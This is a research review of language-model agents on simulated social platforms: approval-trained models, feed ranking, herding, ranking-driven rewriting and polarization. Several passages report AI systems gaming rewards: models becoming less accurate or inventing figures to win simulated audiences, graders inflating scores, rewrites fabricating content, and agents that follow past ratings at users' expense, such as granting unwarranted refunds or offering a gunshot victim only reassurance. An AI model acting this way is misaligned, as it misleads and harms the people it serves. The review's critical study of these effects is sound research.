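Qwen's rate of disinformation after text feedback rose to 4.79% with both audiences. The relative increase was 188.6% in the first experiment and 77.4% in the second, because the untrained model's rate was 1.66% in the first and 2.70% in the second. The audience can't explain the difference between the untrained rates, since an untrained model hasn't learned from any audience and its prompt doesn't describe the readers. The difference therefore gives some idea of how much such low rates vary between samples. It is fairly certain that Qwen became less accurate, but the size of the increase in disinformation is uncertain.

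### Human shoppers

Film characters played by gpt-4o-mini may like things that people don't. El and Zou tested this for sales. They showed people 49 pairs of product descriptions, one from the untrained model and one from the trained model, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The 38 people who passed attention checks gave 925 answers, of which 520, or 56.2%, favored the trained model. That is 6.2 points above an even split, close to the model's 5.9-point gain with simulated shoppers.

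The significance test treats the 925 answers as independent, although about 19 people judged each pair. If one description in a pair is clearly better written, most of the 19 will choose it, so their answers provide less information than answers about 19 different pairs would. With a standard correction for this, the result stays significant at the 5% level if answers about the same pair have a correlation of 0.1, but not if the correlation is 0.2.

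The human test shows that persuasive skill learned from a simulated audience can carry over to people, but not that people reward deception. GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of the trained model's sales pitches as misrepresentation, so misrepresentation can hardly explain why people preferred that model. The participants also didn't judge any social media posts, where readers might already know the facts or reply with a correction. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrication.

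The simulated audience is more realistic when the actual readers are also language models. El and Zou make this point about shopping assistants that buy on a customer's behalf, and it applies equally to social networks whose members are all agents.

### One step, not a race

El and Zou warn of a race to the bottom, but their experiment measures only one step of it. In the test, the trained model competes against its own untrained version, which does not adapt in response, and the simulated readers neither remember earlier posts nor tire of them. In the game-theoretic models, escalation can stop after such a step if the penalty for sensational posts rises faster than their appeal. Testing whether it stops in this setting would require training the winners against each other for several generations and measuring the harm each time, ideally with some readers who can look up the article.

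Companies that sell access to models could also interrupt such a process, at least for their own models. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune gpt-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election job as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media jobs. The restriction thus applied to elections rather than to all training for approval, and it has no effect on open-weight models like Qwen and Llama. Training gpt-4o-mini on the social media task achieved little. With simulated readers based on film characters, rejection fine-tuning raised its win rate by 1.7 points, and text feedback lowered it by 1 point.

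### Rewards from real readers

An earlier paper, *Let AI Entertain You* (2023), used generated content and rejection sampling to seek more clicks, reactions and comments on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors. Using data from real readers avoids the problem of made-up audiences but introduces other problems.

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a small Llama model on about 400,000 Reddit comments from 14,000 communities to predict whether a comment would succeed, based on its text and context. They counted a comment as successful if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. The model was right 71% of the time on new comments. They then used its predictions as the reward for training six other models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and shifts toward those that score higher. They trained each model twice, once with ordinary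 chat prompts and once with Reddit conversations.

After training with ordinary prompts, toxicity fell in five of the six models and barely changed in the other. After training with Reddit conversations, it rose in three and fell in three. The training conversations seem to have affected toxicity more than the votes did. Agents in simulated networks constantly read one another's posts, so they may become more hostile because of what they read, even if hostility isn't rewarded.

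Truthfulness fell more. With ordinary prompts, all six models did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Scott and Roberts say that this happened in all conditions, but their figures show that with Reddit conversations three models got worse and three got better. They conclude that rewards from social media favor misconceptions. The results with ordinary prompts fit that conclusion, and the models' general knowledge fell by no more than three percentage points, so forgetting alone does not explain the decline. But Scott and Roberts did not compare these rewards with an arbitrary one, and the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

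A study of news headlines, *From What Works to Why It Works*, shows over-optimization more clearly. Publishers often show different headlines for the same article to different readers and count the clicks. Ordinary fine-tuning on the results of such tests raised the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. The headlines also became more exaggerated, and their vocabulary narrowed. The word had done well in some comparisons, and the model generalized from them. Readers on a live platform would presumably tire of it, but a fixed set of past clicks can't reflect that. Training the model together with tested hypotheses about why headlines succeed reduced the problem.

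### A reward for agreeing with the audience

The result also depends on what the simulated readers respond to. Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues (2024), in *Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models*, used a formula for readers instead of a language model. Each user has an opinion x between 0 and 1, and a classifier gives each post a tone s on the same scale. A user who sees the post engages with it if

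|s − x| ≤ 0.2

and then passes it on to followers, who apply the same rule. If A users end up engaging, the poster's reward is

R = √(f × A)

where f is a readability score that rises with the complexity of the text. The poster was Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, which had to complete phrases such as "Cats are the most…". It had no competitor.

Reinforcement learning taught the model to match its audience's tone. In networks with negative opinions, untrained models kept writing cheerful posts that few users passed on. The trained model learned to write negative posts, and it reached more users there than far larger models without this training, including GPT-4o. The same happened on networks reconstructed from Twitter data on the Brexit referendum and an Italian constitutional referendum. When Coppolillo and colleagues first trained the model on the whole Brexit network, it favored the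 Leave side. They then trained it separately on the Leave and Remain communities, and it learned to suit each one.

This reward doesn't generally favor extreme posts. Suppose opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and everyone sees the post. A post with a tone of 0.5 appeals to users between 0.3 and 0.7, or 40% of the total. A post with a tone of 1 appeals only to those above 0.8, or 20%. A moderate tone therefore earns more, unless the poster is in a community that is already extreme. In that case, the best strategy is to match the community's opinions. This could reinforce an existing division, although opinions are fixed in this model and so can't become more polarized.

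The reward doesn't depend on accuracy. One generated post stated that Italy's constitution contradicted the referendum, and it received as much engagement under the formula as a real tweet from the same side. Unlike gpt-4o-mini in El and Zou's experiment, these simulated readers can't prefer a false post because it is more exciting. Coppolillo and colleagues point out that other engagement models could replace theirs, including ones with stubborn users or users who react against what they read. Any escalation found using one of these models would depend partly on its formula.

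### Selection without a stated reward

All these models changed because someone trained them toward a reward. A population of agents can also change because its owners drop accounts that do badly and copy those that do well. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) isolated this process. Its 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions at the start of every call. They had no memory, received no feedback and were not told that they were in a market.

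Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but each token (word fragment) of output cost 1 unit. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it left the market, and a new agent replaced it, using a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. In the second market, an agent that used the initial average of 309 tokens lost 209 units per round and went bankrupt in the fifth round.

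When mistakes were penalized, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When only token use was penalized, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, and average output fell to 160 tokens. The surviving prompts contained lines like "Silence is mandatory". The model has to write out its working to multiply five-digit numbers correctly, so selecting for brevity lowered accuracy even though nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers.

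Unlike El and Zou, Pilgrim and colleagues included a neutral control, in which two randomly chosen agents left each round and copies of random survivors replaced them. Accuracy in the control rose from 38% to 67%, apparently because rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate, though the change was not statistically significant over ten runs. Charging for tokens reduced accuracy from 37% in the first round to 10%, but the harm is larger when measured against the control's 67%.

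This market had no posts, readers or likes, and the arithmetic task was chosen because length and accuracy were known to go together. The market is still relevant to social networks because the same kind of selection can happen there. Someone who runs hundreds of accounts and keeps only the popular ones is selecting for whatever traits accompany popularity, even without writing a harmful instruction or training a model. Inaccuracy may be one of those traits for some models but not others. Training to win over El and Zou's first audience made Qwen more likely to invent numbers and Llama less likely, although the audience preferred the trained version of both.

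## Agents that adapt to likes and rankings without retraining

El and Zou changed their models' weights by training them on audience choices. A model can also adapt in context, with no change to its weights, from just a line of text in its next prompt, such as "your last post got 12 likes". Restrictions on fine-tuning, like OpenAI's refusal to run the election job, do not prevent this.

### Reward hacking inside the prompt

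Reward hacking means raising a score while bypassing or damaging what the score should measure. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent's actions alter what it reads next, which gives it repeated chances to exploit small flaws in its instructions.

In 2024, a team led by Alexander Pan showed that a language model's tweets can become more toxic without retraining. The model repeatedly revised its own tweets to make them more engaging to simulated people, and toxicity rose as a side effect. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, by a different group (Jane Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), contrasts that result with its own. If simulated readers really prefer the more toxic tweet, the engagement score is accurate but doesn't measure the harm, whereas in Jane Pan's experiment the score itself became inaccurate.

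In one experiment, a model edited college application essays while another copy of it graded each version from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. Each of 23 essays by human applicants went through five edits, and three people then graded every version using the same rubric. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the model's grades rose well above the human grades, which fell at the last edit. A fresh copy of the grader that saw one essay at a time, without the earlier exchange, gave grades close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from the shared conversation and not simply from how the model grades essays in general. When the editor and grader saw different numbers of earlier drafts, the gap between model and human grades was no longer statistically significant.

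Many simulated networks resemble the setup that produced the inflation, because one model plays both the posters and the audience, and both read the same thread. Approval may therefore rise partly because the voters have read the thread. Researchers could easily check this by asking a fresh copy of the voting model to score the posts without showing it the thread.

Later evidence suggests that the problem persists as models improve, although Pan and colleagues found a smaller gap with GPT-4. *COBALT* (2026) reports that even the latest models often abandon a correct program when faulty tests mark it as wrong. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues gave seven models a memory of past actions and the feedback on them, then a new request. The 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of them, strong models of the time, including GPT-5,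 Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated what had worked before at the expense of the user or the company. No model did this without the memory. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro only reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing.

Because the researchers wrote these memories by hand, the cases show that models will follow a misleading record of success, but not how often such a record arises. In a longer simulation that addressed this question, a customer service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. By round 60, its safety on the test requests had collapsed. A short experiment could easily miss a change like this because it depends on a single lucky event.

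The evidence from newer models concerns code, refunds and medical advice. It makes a repeat of the tweet result plausible, but it doesn't show that current models would become more toxic in pursuit of likes.

### Twelve agents and a feed ranked by likes

Usman and Williamson's peer-voting experiment of August 2026, PV-SST, tests a weaker kind of feedback. Likes decide which posts the agents read, but an agent gets no reward for earning them. The researchers fixed their design and analysis before they looked at the results, so they couldn't choose whichever outcome looked best.

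The 448 runs combine seven open-weight models, four policy questions, four random seeds and four conditions. Four of the models form a core group, one each from the Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and Granite families. The other three are larger versions of the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral models. In the control condition, agents see only the topic. In the second, they read five posts from the previous round, ranked by likes. In the third and fourth, an attacker's post takes one of the five places. The attacker has one account in one of these conditions and four in the other.

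To compare wording, the software turns each final post into a list of word weights. A word gets a high weight if the post uses it often and few other posts use it. The similarity of two posts with weights aᵢ and bᵢ is the cosine

similarity = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / (√(Σᵢ aᵢ²) × √(Σᵢ bᵢ²))

It is 0 if the posts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. The software averages it over all 66 pairs of agents. The main comparisons are below, with 95% intervals in brackets.

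| Comparison | Four core models | Three larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of wording: ranked feed minus topic only | +0.0082 (0.0043 to 0.0121) | +0.0109 (0.0069 to 0.0151) |
| Agents who kept to their side: ranked feed minus topic only | −3.9 points (−6.8 to −1.6) | −1.0 point (−3.1 to 0.4) |
| Opinion shift toward the attacker: four accounts minus one | +0.057 (−0.009 to 0.125) | −0.040 (−0.113 to 0.035) |

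The increase in similarity is reliable but very small. If every post had 20 different words of equal weight, one more shared word would raise a pair's similarity by 0.05, so the average rise of 0.0082 would amount to about one extra shared word for every six pairs. The rise appeared for all four topics in both groups of models, and for every model except the small Gemma. The measure compares vocabulary, and two agents can use the same words to defend opposite opinions.

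The result on minority views is weaker. Six agents began each run on one designated side of the question, and the researchers counted how many were still there at the end. In the core group, the 3.9-point loss is 15 fewer agents out of 384. Of those 15, 12 came from a single model, Qwen 3.5 4B, whose results alone might have suggested that ranked feeds suppress minority views. The other three core models lost about one point on average, as did the larger models, whose interval includes zero.

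### One attacker or four

People often assume that a message persuades more when several accounts repeat it, but several accounts usually also reach more readers, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. Usman and Williamson held reach constant. Every agent saw exactly one hostile post in each of the last five rounds, or 60 views per run, whether the attacker had one account or four. The attack pushed for the policy in half the runs and against it in the rest.

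Agents recorded their opinions on a scale from −3 to +3, and the outcome was the average shift in the direction of the attack. The researchers decided before the experiment that four accounts would have a general advantage over one only if the difference was positive overall, for at least three of the four core models, and for at least two-thirds of the topics. The difference was positive for three core models but only two of the four topics. The larger models shifted further under one account than under four, and this difference was significant for the larger Qwen.

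The upper end of the core interval, 0.125, is about 2% of the six-point scale, so any advantage from splitting a message among accounts was small under these conditions. But the conditions also removed much of what might make a group persuasive. No agent saw two of the four accounts in the same round, so none could notice several strangers agreeing side by side. The experiment also did not test a campaign that fills a feed or votes up its own posts.

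### Why ranking and exposure remain entangled

The topic-only group read no peer posts, so the rise of 0.0082 in similarity combines the effect of reading posts with the effect of ranking them. The two effects could have opposite signs. For example, if reading peer posts raised similarity by 0.02, ranking must have lowered it by 0.0118.

The unranked condition that Usman and Williamson propose as the next step would not fully separate the effect of likes from the effect of reading the same posts. A ranked feed gives all twelve agents nearly the same five posts, while random selection gives each agent a different five. Reading the same posts could make agents write alike even if those posts were chosen at random. To isolate the role of likes, the experiment would also need a condition that shows every agent the same five random posts.

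*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) avoids the exposure problem by showing every agent the same 48 newly generated songs. Its design comes from Music Lab, an experiment with people in which visible download counts made the success of unknown songs more unequal and less predictable. Agents chose four songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In one condition they saw no counts. In another they saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song, with the titles in random order. In a third they saw the same kind of counts, with the titles ordered from most to least recommended. The experiment covered 13 models and 168,480 agents.

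To measure how far the counts pulled agents away from their independent choices, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is song i's share of recommendations with counts visible and qᵢ is its share without them. If the counts had no effect, D would be close to zero. All 13 models diverged significantly when the counts were visible, even in random order. Ordering the songs by popularity increased the divergence in 12 models. Most models showed no particular preference for titles near the top of a random list, so the order probably mattered because it drew attention to popularity. The prompt in that condition also told agents that the list was in order of recommendations, which would have the same effect.

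Early popularity then led to further popularity. For all 13 models in the ordered condition, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did. Among people in the original Music Lab, choices moved back toward the better-liked songs in the second half of the experiment in 15 of 16 groups. The models showed no consistent shift of this kind. The comparison is approximate because people listened to and downloaded recordings, whereas the agents read lyrics.

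If votes for posts behave in the same way, many likes are due to early luck. An agent that treats likes as evidence that its style works will often imitate posts that succeeded by chance, and its style will drift in different directions in different runs.

More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between a general capability score and divergence was −0.85 in the ordered condition. GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. Usman and Williamson used modestly sized models with reasoning switched off, as many researchers do to save money on simulations. Such simulations may exaggerate how readily current frontier models follow a crowd.

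### What makes an agent press like

The Music Lab agents had to choose four songs, but an agent on a social network can also ignore everything. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, from March 2026, examines whether agents choose to engage in a copy of the Chinese platform Weibo. Its 558 agents, modeled on real users and all running on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, could read a post, like it, repost it or quote it with a comment. The experimenters varied the number of posts in view, from about 7 to about 33, and the prompt's description of normal behavior.

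Agents engaged less with longer feeds. With no statement about norms in the prompt, the odds that an agent would respond to a post were 73% lower in the longest feed than in the shortest. Adding a statement about norms mainly changed the kind of response. Without one, reposts made up less than 0.2% of actions. When the prompt described reposting as typical, reposts rose to between 1.6% and 5.5%, and likes became rarer. In one version, the prompt included a statement that about 80% of responses were likes and 15% were reposts, but reposts stayed below 0.2% of actions, so agents didn't simply copy the proportions they were given.

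Default prompts can also contain such cues, so the experimenters recommend including a condition with no stated norm. The same caution applies to research on harm, because telling agents that a platform's users are typically combative may cause more of the resulting hostility than the feed does.

For each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a post's earlier likes and reshares, the odds of a response were 102 times higher. In the shortest feed with no stated norm, this corresponds to a rise in the chance of a response from 6% to 86%. Some of this association may come from the posts' own appeal, because the counts weren't assigned at random and the regression has no term for appeal. A post that appeals to one agent will probably appeal to the next, particularly when the same model runs them all, so appealing posts would collect likes even if every count were hidden. Hashemi and colleagues' comparison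 of visible and hidden counts is therefore better evidence that popularity itself influences agents. A Weibo simulation could test for the same effect by giving randomly chosen posts a few false likes.

### A cap that hid the effect of the feed

A limit on activity can completely hide an effect. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, agents discussed a fictional mayoral election and read ten posts at a time. One feed showed the latest posts from accounts the agent followed. The other two picked posts similar to the agent's profile and recent activity, one using a general language tool to measure similarity and the other using a tool trained on Twitter data. None of the feeds ranked posts by likes.

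The researchers expected the curated feeds to produce more activity. They first limited each agent to 12 actions per episode, and the averages for all three feeds were close to that limit, at more than 11. They then raised the limit to 20. The table gives the average number of actions per active agent per episode for Qwen3.5-4B.

| Setting | Followed accounts, latest first | General recommender | Twitter-trained recommender |
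|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 12 | 11.21 | 11.37 | 11.41 |
| Limit of 20 | 15.60 | 16.38 | 16.91 |
| Strict request to act realistically | 10.08 | 10.63 | 10.70 |
| Same request, with reasoning before acting | 2.11 | 2.09 | 2.14 |

With the higher limit, the gap between the chronological feed and the Twitter-trained one grew from 0.20 to 1.31 actions and became statistically significant over ten matched runs.

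With the higher limit, agents responded 16 times to ten posts, which few people would do. Asking them to behave realistically reduced their activity, and asking them to reason first cut it to about two actions. The differences between feeds were then no longer significant. Under the strict request, the Twitter-trained feed still produced 6% more activity than the chronological one, compared with 8% before, so the effect may remain but be too small for ten runs to detect reliably. With a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, the same request left a clear gap of 25%.

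The requests also changed what agents did. When agents reasoned first, original posts fell from 28% to 3% of actions, while likes rose to 40%. So an instruction meant only to make agents less hectic could remove most of the new text in which escalation might appear.

### Twenty rounds of rewriting for a ranker

*CHASE*, published in August 2026, adapts the text itself to a ranking. The setting is closer to a search engine than a social network. Creators supply documents that answer a query, and a language model ranks them. The paper covers six domains (retail, video games, books, web pages, news and debate), with 20 queries in each and five to ten documents per query.

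In every round, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the documents. A simple statistical model then identifies what the top 10% have in common, using 25 features such as length, number of headings and frequency of quotations. It selects the five most informative features and sets the winners' average on each as the target. GPT-5.4-mini has about a 29% chance of rewriting each losing document toward that target, and it must preserve the facts and invent nothing. The learning happens in the statistical model, and the creators neither plan nor knowingly compete.

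Claude Haiku 4.5, which has no part in ranking or rewriting, scores each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. The researchers then calculate the rank correlation between these scores and each document's closeness to the winners' profile. If the correlation is high, the features that the ranker favors are a good guide to quality.

| Domain | Quality at start | Quality at round 20 | Alignment at start | Alignment at round 20 |
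|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 3.51 | 3.62 | 0.110 | 0.063 |
| Video games | 2.27 | 2.23 | 0.129 | 0.062 |
| Books | 3.02 | 2.84 | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| Web | 2.91 | 2.83 | 0.202 | 0.095 |
| News | 2.20 | 2.19 | 0.164 | 0.060 |
| Debate | 3.03 | 3.03 | 0.104 | 0.039 |

Judged quality changed little, by an average of −0.03 points across the six domains. It rose in retail and fell most in books. Alignment, the correlation between a document's resemblance to the winners and its quality, was lower at the end in all six domains. It was already weak at the start, when no correlation exceeded about 0.2.

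Alignment also changed unevenly. In news, it fell at first, rose to 0.191 at round 15, above its starting value, and dropped to 0.060 at round 20. If the simulation had ended at round 15, one of the six domains would have shown an improvement.

Two controls help to interpret the decline. When the researchers ranked the documents repeatedly without rewriting them, the similarity among documents necessarily stayed the same. A more informative control, run in three of the six domains, kept the rewriting but replaced the winners' features with randomly chosen targets. Alignment then changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 when documents followed the ranker. Rewriting to follow the ranker thus reduced alignment more than rewriting toward random targets, although in news the random targets still produced a decline about a third as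 large. The debate comparison is less informative because alignment in that control started at only 0.009 and had little room to fall.

The documents hardly became more alike, although the name CHASE refers to content homogenization. Their average similarity, measured by meaning rather than shared words, rose by at most 0.014 in five domains and fell in retail.

A check of 3,472 rewrites found invented content in 3.4% of them, despite the instruction to invent nothing. Some targets made invention more likely, since a request to add expert quotations is hard to satisfy honestly if the document has none. A document that never wins would be rewritten almost six times in 20 rounds. If each rewrite had an independent 3.4% risk, nearly one in five such documents would end up with at least one fabrication. The judge's quality scores did not fall correspondingly, perhaps because a well-placed false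 detail can make a text look more complete.

### Toxicity, sameness, quality and activity

These studies measured different outcomes, so their results don't combine into a single finding that feedback makes content worse. Only Alexander Pan's tweet experiment measured toxicity. Usman and Williamson measured sameness of wording and shifts of opinion, CHASE mainly measured quality and its relation to ranking, and the Weibo and election simulations measured activity. Hashemi and colleagues measured how votes concentrate, in a task where agents wrote no posts.

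These outcomes can change independently. Agents that all adopt the same polite phrases become more alike and less toxic. A feed can double likes without changing the text of any post, and a document can rise in a ranking while its quality stays the same. Among these studies, the only evidence that feedback in the prompt makes posts more toxic is therefore one 2024 experiment with a simulated audience.

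Part of the gap could be filled with little effort. Usman and Williamson have published all their posts and votes, so anyone with a toxicity classifier could score the posts round by round and compare the ranked feed with the topic-only control. Their agents had no incentive to collect likes, however, so testing whether competition raises toxicity would require a new experiment that gives agents this incentive.

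## Polarization in simulated platforms

In most of the experiments so far, agents could not choose whom they read. On a social network, users choose whom to follow, and those choices can split the network into camps even if nobody's opinion changes. Users' opinions can also move apart as they talk. Simulated platforms have produced both kinds of polarization, but it is often unclear how much came from interaction and how much the researchers had already written into the agents.

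### A minimal platform with 500 agents

In August 2025, Larooij and Törnberg built a simple platform to see whether the common problems of social media would appear. Their 500 personas come from the American National Election Studies, a large survey of US voters, and a language model added occupations and hobbies. At each of 10,000 steps, one agent can write a post about a news headline or repost something from its feed. Half of the feed consists of popular posts by agents it doesn't follow. An agent that reposts sees the author's biography and follower count and can then follow the author. The main runs used GPT-4o-mini, and runs with Llama and DeepSeek models produced the same general pattern.

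The agents mostly followed members of their own party. On average over five runs, only about 8 in 100 follower ties crossed party lines (an E-I index of −0.84). Grouping the accounts by their ties alone produced clusters that closely matched the parties.

Attention was also very unequal. The top tenth of accounts had 75–80% of all followers. The average post got 1.1 reposts, while the most popular post in a run got about 243.

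Agents that were more partisan had slightly more followers and reposts. The correlation between partisanship and follower count was 0.11, which accounts for only about 1% of the variation in follower counts, and in one of the five runs the correlation was 0.01. The correlation between partisanship and reposts was 0.09. Larooij and Törnberg connect this pattern to the "social media prism", the idea that platforms make politics look more extreme than it is, but they acknowledge that the correlation is weak.

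Larooij and Törnberg explain all three results by a loop between reposting and following. Agents repost what they react to, which exposes the original poster to new readers, some of whom become followers. Partisan reactions therefore shape the network, which in turn affects what agents see next. They conclude that the problems may lie in this basic structure and not in recommendation algorithms, which they describe as absent from their platform. But the platform selects strangers' posts by popularity, which is a simple recommendation algorithm. One of their tests indicates how much this selection mattered.

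### Six redesigns and their trade-offs

Larooij and Törnberg tested six changes that other researchers had proposed. Four changed only how the platform selected the five posts from strangers, and two hid information. The figures below are averages over five runs.

| Redesign | Most followers of one account | Most reposts of one post | Link between partisanship and reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | 243 | Weak |
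| Newest posts first | 56 | 57 | Stronger |
| Favor posts with few reposts | 132 | 121 | No measurable change |
| Favor posts from the other party | 188 | 181 | Little change |
| Favor empathy and reasoning | 168 | 180 | Much weaker |
| Hide repost and follower counts | 190 | 169 | Little change |
| Hide biographies | 192 | 200 | Little change |

Chronological order reduced inequality the most, lowering the Gini coefficient from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts. If the same number of follower ties had been distributed randomly among accounts, the follower coefficient would have been about 0.21, so showing popular posts accounted for roughly half of the inequality beyond chance. Partisan separation, however, did not decrease. The claim that the problems don't depend on algorithms is therefore much better supported for separation than for inequality.

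Chronological order also strengthened the link between partisanship and reach. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more in a feed that doesn't select for popularity. There is also a statistical possibility. The correlation is

r = b × (spread of partisanship) / (spread of follower counts)

where b is the number of extra followers that goes with one more unit of partisanship, and spread means standard deviation. Under chronological order the accounts with huge followings disappeared, so the spread of follower counts fell. If it halved and b stayed the same, r would double from 0.11 to 0.22, although partisan agents had gained no followers. Against this, favoring posts with few reposts also narrowed the spread, though by less, and the correlation did not measurably change. Reporting b alongside r would show which explanation is right.

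Bridging-based ranking is meant to favor posts that opposing groups are both likely to value. The version here used Perspective API to score the text of each post for qualities such as empathy and reasoning, regardless of whether both parties liked it. This version was the only redesign that substantially weakened the link between partisanship and reach. It also moved the E-I index from −0.84 to −0.74, raising cross-party ties from about 8 in 100 to about 13. One of the five runs without a redesign also reached −0.74, so the gain is probably real but small.

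However, attention became slightly more concentrated, because a few high-scoring posts took much of the visibility. The most popular account had fewer followers than before, but the Gini coefficient can still rise if a small group gains at the expense of everyone else. Agents also became more selective, following an author 64% of the time when they had the chance, down from 74%.

Showing agents more posts from the other party had little effect, because they kept engaging with their own side. Hiding the counts made agents more willing to follow others (82%), apparently because they had been using follower counts to screen out unpopular accounts, but the parties stayed just as separate.

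Larooij and Törnberg made each redesign more extreme than a company would probably accept, so they treat its effects as upper limits. This assumes that people would respond no more strongly than the agents did. If the agents are more partisan than people, people shown their opponents' posts might well follow more opponents than the agents did, and the true effect could be larger.

Other researchers have questioned whether such simulations can test redesigns. Li and colleagues point out that reproducing known patterns validates the simulated environment, but that the effect of an intervention needs a separate comparison with people. *Position* (Li and Tao, 2026) argues that plausible role-play does not establish valid human behavior. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing which agents served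 as hubs shifted the polarization scores of a simulated echo chamber. Larooij and Törnberg share much of this concern. They called their findings a starting point, and their review of the field, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, concludes that language models may make simulations harder to validate.

### Agents that change their minds

The personas on this platform never change, so agents can polarize only by choosing whom to follow. In other simulations, agents' opinions can change. *Decoding Echo Chambers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) placed 50 agents in fixed networks for 30 simulated days and recommended like-minded neighbors to them. Clear echo chambers formed in networks with tight clusters or a few large hubs, but not in random ones. Showing an opposing view to agents that took a strong stance reduced the echo chambers, as did giving agents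 with extreme views general reminders that most issues are complex.

In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2026) also let the network change. Most of their networks have 1,000 agents. The agents have no biography, age or party, only an opinion on one issue, which can be strongly left, left, neutral, right or strongly right. At the start, 40% are neutral and few are extreme. In each round, an agent writes reasons for its opinion, keeps its current partner or takes a random new one, and writes a message to persuade that partner. Agents then update their opinions after reading the messages they receive.

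Piao and colleagues used GPT-3.5, by now an old model, for their main experiments. The share of neutral agents fell from 40% to 22.5% on party preference, to 5.1% on an abortion ban and to 0.4% on gun control. Opinions began to spread out within ten rounds. They report comparable results with GPT-4o, ChatGLM, Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3.

At first the left-leaning camp was much larger. To find out why, the researchers paired agents that already agreed and let them talk once. Right-leaning agents sometimes switched to the left, but the reverse never happened. Some agents also contradicted their assigned opinions. One supposedly neutral agent wrote, "I strongly support the Democratic party".

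Piao and colleagues then had agents check their messages and opinions for consistency and rewrite any that were inconsistent. This reduced inconsistency by 9.4% to 52.2%, depending on the issue, and the two camps became about equal in size. Piao and colleagues conclude that polarization comes from interaction and not from the model's political bias. The test supports a narrower conclusion, that polarization doesn't require a bias toward one side. About half or more of the inconsistency remained, and a model could also have a bias toward taking sides that affects left and right equally. The checks might also discourage agents from moderating their views, since an agent that must stay consistent is less free to change its mind.

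### Why the camps form

Piao and colleagues propose that agents polarize through argument accumulation, a mechanism from an older theory. An agent that talks mostly with like-minded partners hears more and more arguments for its own side, and its opinion hardens. Consistent with this, the agents that became more extreme had gathered more supporting arguments, and opinions became more extreme after contact with like-minded but more radical agents. Contact with opponents didn't reliably moderate agents' opinions and sometimes made them more extreme.

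The share of conversations within a camp also rose by 157% to 383%, reaching 48.5% to 88.3% of the total. Part of this rise would occur even if agents had no preference for their own side. Suppose 40% of agents are neutral and 30% belong to each of two camps. If they talk at random, 18% of conversations are between members of the same camp (0.3² + 0.3²). If the neutral agents then split equally between the camps and everyone still talks at random, that share becomes 50%, a rise of 178%.

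A better test used a random or static network instead of the one the agents had formed themselves. Almost all the agents then joined one camp instead of moderating their views. Two camps therefore seem to persist because agents choose their own partners.

This affects how to read the polarization score, which is

S = Σₖ |k| × fₖ

where k runs from −2 (strongly left) to +2 (strongly right) and fₖ is the share of agents with that opinion. If half the agents are at each extreme, S is 2, the maximum. If all of them are strongly left, S is also 2. The score therefore measures how extreme opinions are, whether or not anyone disagrees.

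### Five attempts to undo it

Piao and colleagues tested five interventions on a network that had already polarized over party preference and followed each from round 35 to round 40. Their reported confidence intervals imply that polarization fell when agents interacted with random partners and when they sought out diverse partners.

| Intervention | Reduction in polarization score |
|---|---|
| Agents talk to random partners | About 3% |
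| Agents hear only from moderate opponents | About 2% |
| Prompt asks agents to seek out diverse partners | About 0.5% |
| Prompt asks agents to be open-minded | 11.8% |
| New influencers send everyone neutral messages | 8.8% |

When agents heard only from moderate opponents, they had no like-minded contact, yet their opinions barely changed. Asking agents to seek out diverse partners did little because the network had already settled. Piao and colleagues conclude that changing individuals works better than rewiring a polarized network. But the most effective intervention was instructing the agents to be open-minded, which partly tests whether a language model follows instructions, and a platform can't expect its users to obey the same instruction.

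The statistical tests are also weaker than they look because they treat six consecutive rounds as independent observations, although each round starts from the opinions of the previous one. They can't show how much the results would vary if the experiment were repeated. A change to the network may also need more than five rounds to take effect.

In a separate experiment, neutral influencers reduced polarization by 28.5%, while left- and right-leaning influencers increased it. That experiment used only 100 agents, so its result isn't directly comparable with the 8.8%.

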